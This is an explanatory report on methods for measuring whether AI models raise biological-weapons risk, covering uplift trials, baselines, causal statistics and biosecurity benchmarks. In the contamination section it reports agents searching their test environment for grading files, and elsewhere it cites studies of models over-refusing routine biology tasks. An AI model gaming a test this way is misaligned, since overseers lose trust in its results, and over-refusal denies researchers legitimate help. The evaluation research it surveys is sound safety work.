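# How governments, AI developers and researchers can jointly measure whether AI tools raise biological risk

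## What is measured, and why no institution can do it alone

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain laboratory methods, work out why an experiment failed and propose new proteins. Biologists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. The same abilities could help a person who wants to spread disease, and AI developers, governments and research institutes have been trying to measure how much they would help. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to let people build a weapon with and without AI. No single institution has everything needed for the next best experiments, because companies own the models, intelligence services hold the information about threats, and most people who know how to run a laboratory trial work elsewhere.

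Biological misuse means deliberate harm. According to Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026), the World Health Organization and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs define biological weapons by the intentional release of pathogens or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. Such a weapon usually consists of an agent and a means of spreading it, so a person who can grow a pathogen does not yet have a weapon. Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. An AI tool adds to that risk only through counterfactual harm, which is harm that would not have occurred without the tool.

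Informed people disagree about how large the risk is now. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could increase the danger from existing biological weapons or make new ones easier to create, including for non-state groups. Two months earlier, the researcher who led a report by RAND, a US research institute, had said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In The Irish Times' news report *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman saw no scientific consensus on the level of risk.

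Two kinds of AI model are in question. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and produce predictions or new designs rather than advice. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another biological model has generated a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Biological models used to require a specialist to operate them. Language models can now work as agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects such agents to run several biological tools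 in one workflow (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). It is still unclear how much that helps an untrained user.

### Novices and experts

Novices, who have little or no laboratory training, used to find it hard to work out which steps to take, in what order, and why an attempt failed. AI may make this easier. Trained biologists could already do much of the work, but AI may help them do it faster or attempt designs that were out of reach.

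The debate about novices is largely about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and seldom find in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder beginners. Yet o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which suggests that a chatbot can convey some of this practical skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes a similar case, partly from the example of a Norwegian ultranationalist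 who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Because that example involves one man and a chemical product, only trials with beginners can show how far the lesson applies to living material.

Evidence about experts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which researchers used or tried to use Claude for biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Several of the researchers worked in state-supported programmes. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, but said its stronger models would have helped substantially more.

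Evaluators should measure different things for novices and skilled people. For novices, they can count how many finish a task that most beginners fail. Skilled people may finish anyway, so evaluators have to look at the time they saved, the quality of the result, or whether they managed something that nobody in the comparison group could. A null result with novices is therefore weak evidence about skilled people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the chief threat in lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states. In the same survey, 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. These are opinions, and whether novices or skilled people gain more from AI is still debated.

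### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests how well a model, with or without tools, performs specified tasks, usually without a human user taking part. Evaluators might ask virology questions or set a design problem, then score the answers. The score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget.

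A safeguard evaluation tests whether controls such as refusals and filters prevent or limit harmful help. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so a good test also includes legitimate ones. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the models that were best at refusing dangerous prompts were worse at answering permitted ones. Most of the wrong refusals involved prompts close to the line between safe and dangerous knowledge, so defining that line more clearly might prevent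 many of them.

Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with access to an AI system, measured against a stated baseline such as the internet without AI. An uplift study, usually a randomised trial, compares people who have that access with people who do not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks done at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests a gain. A model that misleads its users can instead leave them worse off than the comparison group.

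The three kinds of result can suggest different levels of risk for the same model, as the example of an invented language model, Alder, shows. In the capability evaluation, Alder answers 80% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 40% for specialists. In the safeguard evaluation, its filters stop 97 of 100 harmful requests and only 4 of 100 legitimate ones. For the uplift study, the developer switches the filters off, and 100 beginners attempt a proxy task, which is safe but needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Six of the 50 beginners with Alder succeed, compared with five of the 50 with only the internet. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is 12% divided by 10%, or 1.2.

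These results are compatible because the troubleshooting questions came to Alder complete and well described, whereas a beginner may leave out the detail that matters, fail to recognise a bad answer, or understand a good one but make mistakes in the hands-on work. The filters were off during the trial, so they did not affect the result. Had they been on, a low ratio could have meant either that Alder's advice was useless or that Alder refused to give it. Evaluators therefore need to record the system configuration, meaning the model version, prompts, settings, tools and safeguards.

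The figure of 1.2 is also very imprecise. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.7, so the model could hinder beginners or nearly quadruple their success. If Alder's developer published only the capability score, readers would be alarmed, and if it published only the other two, they would be reassured, even though every number would be accurate.

All three results together would still not measure biological risk. An attack requires a person who wants to carry it out, money, materials, a long run of successful steps and a failure of the defences. A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by which series of steps. An evaluation covers only a few parts of that sequence, under artificial conditions and with participants who wish nobody harm. Evaluators cannot test the whole sequence. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra,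 who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons development may breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often use harmless proxies instead.

Proxies raise the problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that the most common tests were public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which models soon reach the highest scores. Even benchmarks meant to test practical laboratory skill leave out many complications of real work, so a top score is hard to translate into a level of danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the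 gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Safeguard results have the same limit. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of filters around biology assistants, found evidence that a provider's system blocked some actions selectively, but explicitly declined to claim any reduction in biological risk. Present evaluations may overstate the danger or understate it.

### Who holds what

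Because developers hold the models, they can test them before release, run them without filters and, where their terms with customers allow, read what people do with them. Usage records contain information that no test would reveal. When Anthropic searched a month of use that it linked to institutions of hostile states, it counted about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few could also have served harmful ends. The company expects AI providers to gain a view of real-world use that even governments lack.

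That view has gaps, because a developer's records end when a user switches to another company's model, as happened in one of Anthropic's five cases, or runs a downloaded model on a private machine. The larger problem for measurement is that usage records have no comparison group. Anthropic estimated from conversations that Claude had given a researcher limited help, but those conversations do not show what the researcher would have managed without Claude. A developer cannot answer that question convincingly on its own, and it also has a commercial interest in the answer.

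Governments hold threat information: who has shown an interest in biological weapons, what they tried and where they failed. This helps them judge whether a test task resembles a step at which real attackers struggle, which companies and universities cannot easily do. Governments classify much of this information, especially when it concerns other states. They also have the legal power to license dangerous work or require companies to disclose their results, but they often lack access to the model itself. Bettelheim and Owens report that in the United States, AI laboratories and federal officials discuss these risks in voluntary consultations, which leave companies some choice over what they show. An intelligence service working alone could identify the groups to worry about but be unable to tell how much a new model would help them. If it did reach a conclusion, it might have to keep the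 reasons secret.

Universities and independent laboratories have the biological skill, knowledge of trial methods and some independence from the product. They can recruit beginners, supervise them at the bench and judge whether a result counts as success. Their independence also lets them re-examine earlier results. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial that found no significant difference in overall success between beginners with language models and beginners with the internet alone. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that required no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. They could not show that the participants would have succeeded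 with better advice, but many readers had attributed the result to a lack of manual skill, and that explanation now seems incomplete. The reanalysis was possible only because the trial data were shared.

The same episode shows the limits of outside research. The models in the trial were more than a year old by the time the reanalysis appeared in November 2026. An independent laboratory without a developer's cooperation can test only the public version of a model, including its filters, and cannot tell what the next version will do. If it lacks threat information, it may spend months on a task that no attacker would find difficult. Independence from developers also varies, since they often hire specialist evaluators such as SecureBio, and the Frontier Model Forum has helped pay for an uplift study.

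*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing the work according to the assets each group holds. Developers would measure harmful uplift before release and publish scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. Where possible, they would run the human studies with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, because this allows secure coordination and makes results comparable across companies' models. Researchers would contribute theory and preregistered studies large enough to detect an effect.

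### The Paris workshop

About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions met at a workshop on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. RAND organised the workshop with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological security. The organisers sent out questionnaires beforehand and ran three sessions, on risk thresholds, research agendas and collaboration. NTI describes the workshop's first aim as a shared framework for the thresholds in AI development that present unacceptable biological risks.

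*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), published that September, records the proceedings. Participants called for collaborative methods and safe proxy environments for testing general and specialised AI tools against misuse scenarios. They wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios, and favoured "if–then" rules that require an agreed response when a model crosses a stated threshold, even if nobody can quantify the full risk. They also recommended sharing information in ways that protect privacy, so that institutions can pool what they know. According to NTI, experts from the AI safety institutes agreed that help from non-governmental specialists would advance their own research on safeguards.

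The proceedings record the judgement of about two dozen people, and the workshop tested no methods. The if–then rules it favoured depend on the measurements it asked for. Such a rule is useful only while its indicator still separates one generation of models from the next. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a harder group still distinguishes between models.

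Cooperation has continued since Paris. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) covers another workshop, which RAND held with the organisation Helena. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The laboratory's stated task is to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, which is broader than measuring uplift.

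## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

Suppose a beginner completes a laboratory task while using a chatbot. To know whether she succeeded because of the chatbot, researchers would have to watch her attempt the same task without it, starting with the same knowledge. Asking her to repeat the task would not help, because she would have learned from the first attempt. In what statisticians call the potential-outcomes framework, each person has one outcome with the AI and one without, and researchers observe only one of them.

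A randomised trial estimates the effect of the AI by comparing a group that receives it with a group that does not. Because researchers assign participants at random, the two groups should be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else that affects success. The success rate in each group therefore estimates what would have happened if everyone had been in that group. The average effect is the mean, over all participants, of the outcome with the AI minus the outcome without it. When the outcome is either success or failure, this equals the risk difference, which is the success rate with the AI minus the success rate without it. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

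In a hypothetical trial, 5 of 100 beginners succeed at a proxy task with the internet alone, and 10 of another 100 succeed with a new AI model. The risk ratio is 2 and the risk difference is 5 percentage points. With so few successes the ratio would again be imprecise, but this example treats the two rates as the true ones. Readers need both figures. A rise from 1 to 2 successes in 1,000 also has a ratio of 2, but it means one extra success per 1,000 people, compared with 50 for the rise from 5% to 10%.

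The comparison is valid only if "access to the AI" means the same thing for every participant and one person's access does not affect another person's result. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them, who worked on a cybersecurity study, had noticed that the same public model was refusing more requests than before. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison remains fair, but the result describes a product that changed during the study. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the trial no longer has a single treatment. Researchers can avoid these problems by using a frozen version of the model, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to do so.

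Spillover occurs when participants with the AI pass on what they learn to people in the comparison group. It usually makes the AI look less useful than it is. Secret AI use in the comparison group has the same effect, and the trial protocol should prevent it.

### Which baseline serves which decision

In the same invented trial, suppose an older model that anyone can use for free already allows 9 of 100 beginners to succeed. The new model still adds 5 percentage points over the internet alone, but it adds only 1 over the older model, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.1.

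Both results are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release the new model should look mainly at the 1-point difference. If it withholds the model, people with harmful aims can still use the older one, so withholding would prevent about 1 success per 100 attempts. A government deciding how much to spend on screening orders for synthetic DNA, or whether to regulate AI in biology, needs the 5-point difference, because it has to defend against the total risk added by AI tools. The release decision also depends on whether the older model will stay available. If its owner could withdraw it, a regulator might consider restricting both models, and the comparison with the internet alone would matter again.

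Researchers call the added danger marginal risk. The idea became prominent in the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They wanted every analysis to cover the threat, the existing risk and defences, evidence of the added risk, how easily new defences could counter it, and the assumptions made. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

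Their biological example shows how people can disagree without disputing any fact. One group of researchers reported that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Another pointed out that the information was already on the internet. Both claims can be true, because the first is about what a model can do and the second is about the baseline.

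Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, including hypothetical ones. To find out whether a model is more dangerous as a download than as an online service, evaluators should compare it with the online service and test that service's safeguards instead of assuming that they work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

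A conclusion about marginal risk also applies only to the models available at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged that, compared with internet access, access to information through the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack. Fourteen months later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported their fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks, also compared with internet access. The two findings do not contradict each other, because a gain on such tasks does not necessarily mean a higher risk of attack. But the 2024 judgement should not be cited as evidence about later models.

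*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that capability thresholds often refer to an increase in what people can do without specifying whether people in the baseline already have AI. It also finds that organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that doubled a beginner's chance of success, the new model in the invented trial would need them when compared with the internet alone, but would fall far short of the threshold when compared with the older model. Unless the rule fixed the baseline in advance, a developer could therefore choose the outcome by choosing the baseline.

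### Successes that needed the AI

The average effect helps people decide what to do next. After an event, they may instead ask whether it would have happened without the AI. This question concerns the probability of necessity, which is the share of successes with the AI that would not have occurred without it. If each success were an attack, this share would be the proportion of those attacks that counted as counterfactual harm.

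The risk ratio (RR) is enough to calculate the probability of necessity if the groups are comparable and nobody who would have succeeded without the AI fails because of it. In the invented trial, 10 of the 100 people with the new model succeeded, and under these conditions about 5 of them would have succeeded anyway. The other 5 needed the model, so the probability of necessity is 50%. Measured against the older model, it is only 10%, because 9 of the 10 would have succeeded with that one. In general, the probability equals the risk difference divided by the success rate with the AI, or 1 − 1/RR.

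Tian and Pearl proved this result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) and remarked that people who attribute effects to causes rarely state the assumptions behind it. They also showed that, under the same conditions, the risk difference equals the share of all participants for whom the treatment determines the outcome. In the invented trial, that share is 5 people in 100.

Courts have used the same reasoning. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants in which a US federal court required evidence that the implants had doubled the risk of disease. A risk ratio of 2 means the probability of necessity is at least 50%, which many people read as "more likely than not".

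But a model can also cause someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. In the 2025 laboratory trial that Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined, the models often gave wrong advice, and a participant who trusted it might have done better with a search engine. Suppose the new model in the invented trial misleads the five people in 100 who would have succeeded alone, so that they fail, and helps ten others succeed who would have failed. The trial would again show 5 successes without the model and 10 with it. This time, though, none of the ten would have succeeded without the model, so the probability of necessity is 100%.

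So when AI hurts some users' performance, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound. The upper bound is the failure rate without the AI divided by the success rate with it, capped at 100%. Here that is 95% divided by 10%, so the upper bound is 100%, and the trial shows only that between half and all of the successes needed the model. Recruiting more people would make the two success rates more precise but would not close the gap between the bounds, because nobody observes the same person in both conditions.

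Information about the participants can narrow it. Zhang, Wang and Miao give a numerical example with two equally large groups. Treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. The overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the treatment appears to reduce success. Yet at least 60% of the successes with treatment would not have happened without it, because the first group's success rate would have been only 10%. If the first group were beginners and the second were experienced people whom a chatbot misled, reporting only the average would hide real help to the beginners. Uplift studies therefore need to record prior skill and report results by group.

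Researchers disagree about whether such individual comparisons should guide decisions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens and colleagues, 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. It describes two medical treatments with the same average effect. The first kills nobody who would have recovered untreated. Of every 100 patients given the second, 10 who would have recovered untreated die. Most people would call the second treatment more harmful, but comparing only averages would rate the two as equal.

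The objection applies only partly to AI. Imagine two models that both raise beginners' success rate from 5% to 10%. Out of 100 people, the first model helps five succeed who would otherwise have failed, and misleads nobody. The second helps ten such people but misleads the five who would have succeeded without it, so they fail. If everyone had to keep using the tool, both models would lead to the same number of successes, and a government concerned with the total danger could ignore the difference. But outside a trial, people can stop using a tool that misleads them. If the five noticed the bad advice and went back to the internet, the second model would raise the success rate to 15%. Evaluators could test for this by letting participants choose when to use the AI and recording whether they recognised its mistakes.

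*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the event would have happened later or not at all. A risk ratio misses events that would have happened later but still within the study period. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of a person who dies during a study and would have died later, but still before it ended, without the exposure. The number of deaths by the end is the same either way. Likewise, if a trained biologist finishes a task in three weeks with AI and would have needed seven without it, an eight-week trial records a success in both conditions and a ratio of 1. Recording finishing times would reveal the difference, but evaluators would still have to decide whether harm that AI merely brings forward counts as counterfactual harm. It should count if the delay without AI would have given the authorities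 time to intervene, because they might have prevented the harm.

All these figures measure success at a test task. To estimate harm from them, evaluators also have to account for rare events and long chains of steps.

### A baseline that keeps moving

A few years ago, giving a comparison group only the internet was realistic. Search engines now contain AI, so hardly anyone outside a trial still works without it. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers gave their comparison groups very different resources, from basic internet search to human experts or other software. Their interviewees pointed out that language models add to people's existing tools instead of replacing one. Programmers, for example, had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants.

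Each open-weight model released becomes a lasting part of the baseline for later models, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded. A company can still restrict or shut down a model it runs on its own computers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports an estimate by Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

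OpenAI's gpt-oss models show how this affects a release. Before publishing them in August 2025, OpenAI compared the larger model with existing ones on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and about the same as open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. On that test, gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, although OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. After the release, the next developer could include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

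This can lead to what one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose regulators allow any release that raises beginners' success rate by no more than 1 percentage point over the best model already available. The new model in the invented example passes, with a success rate of 10%. If ten more releases add 1 point each, they all pass too, but 20% of beginners now succeed, four times the rate with the internet alone. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made almost no difference. Developers also benefit from one another's releases, because each one makes the next model's effect look smaller.

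The problem is worse because small increases in risk are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group, and to detect a rise from 9% to 10%, it needs about 13,500 in each. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. A trial of realistic size would therefore almost always find no significant difference between a new model and a slightly weaker one. If a rule counted that result as reassuring, every model in a series could pass even if each were a little more dangerous than the last.

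Average effects at least let evaluators reconstruct the total. If they test every model on the same task with comparable people, the differences at each step from the internet to the last model add up to the total difference, and the ratios multiply. This doesn't hold for every measure. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows how a series of comparisons can go wrong when it counts the individuals who do better or worse. In its invented example, one-sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die within a year, and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant form.

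At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Each change therefore looks harmless, yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that decision-makers should assign a value to each outcome and compare the averages. On the simple scale in their example, all three options have the same average.

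The reversal can happen when evaluators score how far each participant gets through a task. If they approved each model because no more people advanced than fell back compared with the previous model, they could eventually approve one that took most people further than the internet did. This cannot happen when participants can only succeed or fail, because the number of people helped minus the number hurt then equals the change in successes.

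### Keeping one baseline fixed

One remedy is to choose a historical baseline, such as the internet before chatbots became common, and measure every model against it. In the invented example, the eleventh release would appear as a rise from 5% to 20%, which a trial of ordinary size could detect. Results from different years and developers would be comparable, and no company could improve its result by waiting for a competitor to release something. A fixed baseline also suits governments, which need to know whether defences designed before these tools existed are still adequate.

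One objection to a baseline fixed in a past year is that it is hard to recreate. Researchers can block AI tools during a trial, but they cannot recruit people who have never learned from one. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that even if a trial were repeated with the same people six months later, the results would be hard to compare because the participants would have become more familiar with language models. The choice of year is also somewhat arbitrary, and an outdated baseline can mislead as badly as a moving one. Defences change too, so if screening has improved since the chosen year, a rise in beginners' success overstates the rise in danger.

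A fixed baseline can also lead to poor release decisions. Once freely available models have raised success to 19%, withholding a model that would raise it to 20% prevents very little, yet measured against the fixed baseline, that model appears to add 15 points. A weaker model that gets people to 15% would appear to add 10 points, even though it adds nothing to what they can already do. A regulator who relied on this comparison alone might block harmless and useful products while the freely available models that created the danger stayed online.

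These objections are strong against using a fixed baseline to decide on individual releases, but much weaker against using it to track AI's total effect, where the approximate size of a large change matters more than the exact starting point. A trial could serve both purposes by comparing three groups: one with the internet but no AI, one with the best freely available model, and one with the new model. The third group would be worth including mainly when evaluators expected a large jump, since a trial could not detect a small one.

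Open-weight models could make the tracking easier. Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier work. A downloaded model stays the same, so evaluators could store one with its settings and tools and include it in trials for years. A change in its users' success would then reveal changes in the participants or in the rest of the internet. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed standard sets of tools for comparison groups, and a stored model could be part of such a set.

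A developer has reason to measure what its own model adds, but little reason to pay for the long series, which measures what the whole industry has added since 2022. A joint programme could maintain that series and require developers to report their own results against the same two baselines.

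## Capability tests that different evaluators can compare

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to run for every new model, but evaluators can run a capability test on each one. If the tasks and the method stay the same, the scores show how a new model compares with earlier ones and with human experts. But methods often differ, so a gap between two published scores may come from the models or from how evaluators tested them.

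### How evaluators build a test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio released in 2025, is a widely used example. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in safety documents for major releases.

Test designers begin with a threat model. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the work plan of an international group of evaluators, a conclusion about risk also requires evidence that the tested ability would remove an obstacle to causing harm or make the harm worse. VCT fits a threat model in which someone has materials and instructions but no specialist to ask when a virus experiment fails.

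The skill to test is therefore troubleshooting. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions, is closer to a test of factual knowledge, and Epoch AI thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. Another common test, ProtocolQA, asks models to find errors that its designers planted in published laboratory protocols. Someone planning misuse could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what real obstacle a high-scoring model would remove.

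Virology experts wrote and reviewed VCT's questions. They chose practical problems whose answers should not be on the internet, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The version of July 2026 has 279 questions, 172 of which include images, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model and the tests its developer ran on it. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer selects every true statement and no false one. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selects, and N is the number of questions, then:

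Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one mistake earns nothing.

Next, the designers need a human comparison score. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialities. Exact matching lowers scores because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. She would get the whole question right only 23% of the time (0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23). Someone who is right about 89% of the statements would get 44% of the questions right. A model that scores twice as high as the experts may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement. Exact matching does have the advantage that guessing hardly helps, since a person who ticked the seven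 statements at random would succeed less than 1% of the time.

Evaluators can do too little elicitation or too much. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) warns that default settings can hide abilities a model has, while too much tuning can fit the prompts to the test and give a misleading estimate. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), to which the government AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union belong. The answer format also matters, since VCT was easier for models as ordinary multiple choice, or with open-ended answers, than in the select-every-true-statement format that SecureBio recommends.

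Finally, evaluators repeat the test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. VCT's text-only part has 107 questions. If these are treated as a sample of a wider field of virology problems, a score of 52% on a single run has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. More runs would average out the variation in the model's answers, but they would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 107 questions.

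### What the scores show now

In 2025 the best model on VCT was OpenAI's o3, with 43.8%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026), a review, cites that result, but it is now out of date. Reflection AI later tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the text-only questions. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, more than twice the experts' score of 21.1% on the same questions. Its score can't be compared directly with o3's, because o3 took an earlier version of the test that included images.

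*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents three tasks instead of questions: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, getting a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers make, and programming a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues wanted the tasks to match steps on a pathway to harm, have objective scoring and include a precisely described human baseline. For that baseline, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the tasks without AI. Their mean scores were 33% for DNA design, 22% for getting past the checks and 20% for robot programming, though only 9 to 13 people attempted each task.

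Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% on the robot task. The models were weakest on the screening task, for which nobody had published a method. Three of the eight refused it every time, so the results don't measure how well those three could have done.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. All three experiments produced the intended DNA, a higher success rate than in the computer simulation. The researchers suspect the model had not always checked its own work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person sent it each error message until the program ran. An automated test can therefore underestimate what a model achieves with a human helper, even one who only passes on error messages.

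*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's refusal test, which has 542 prompts written by 15 experts. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic misuse, and models should refuse to answer them for any general user. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, and a model might answer those for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some sound alarming. A developer can raise a model's BioTIER score by changing when the model refuses, even if its biological knowledge stays the same.

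NAAIMES calls a capability test saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models. Most public multiple-choice biology tests have reached this point. Models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. But a test is not necessarily saturated once a model outscores experts. Anthropic described VCT as saturated after Claude Opus 4 passed the expert score, and Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then only 43.8%. Errors in the answer key would lower the highest achievable score, but Epoch AI found it implausible that half the questions were faulty.

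Contamination occurs when a model has seen the questions, or close copies of them, during training. It may then score well by remembering answers it could not have worked out. SecureBio keeps the questions in several of its tests private to reduce this risk, but this makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Agents can also look for answers during a test. Reflection AI examined its records of two ABC-Bench tasks and found that several models had searched their test environment for files about the grading. None found anything that helped, but evaluators who looked only at the scores would have missed these searches.

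### Epoch AI's criticism and the replies

Even a test whose questions models have not seen in training may not measure what it is meant to measure. In June 2025 Epoch AI concluded that developers' evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It objected that the public tests were saturated and that developers disclosed too little about the others. For example, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic had not published the scale, so readers could not tell whether such a score was possible.

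Developers may withhold details to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, but publishing the range of a scoring scale poses little risk. Epoch AI pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since alarming results could delay a release. To its knowledge at the time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI had published nothing about whether they had run biological evaluations.

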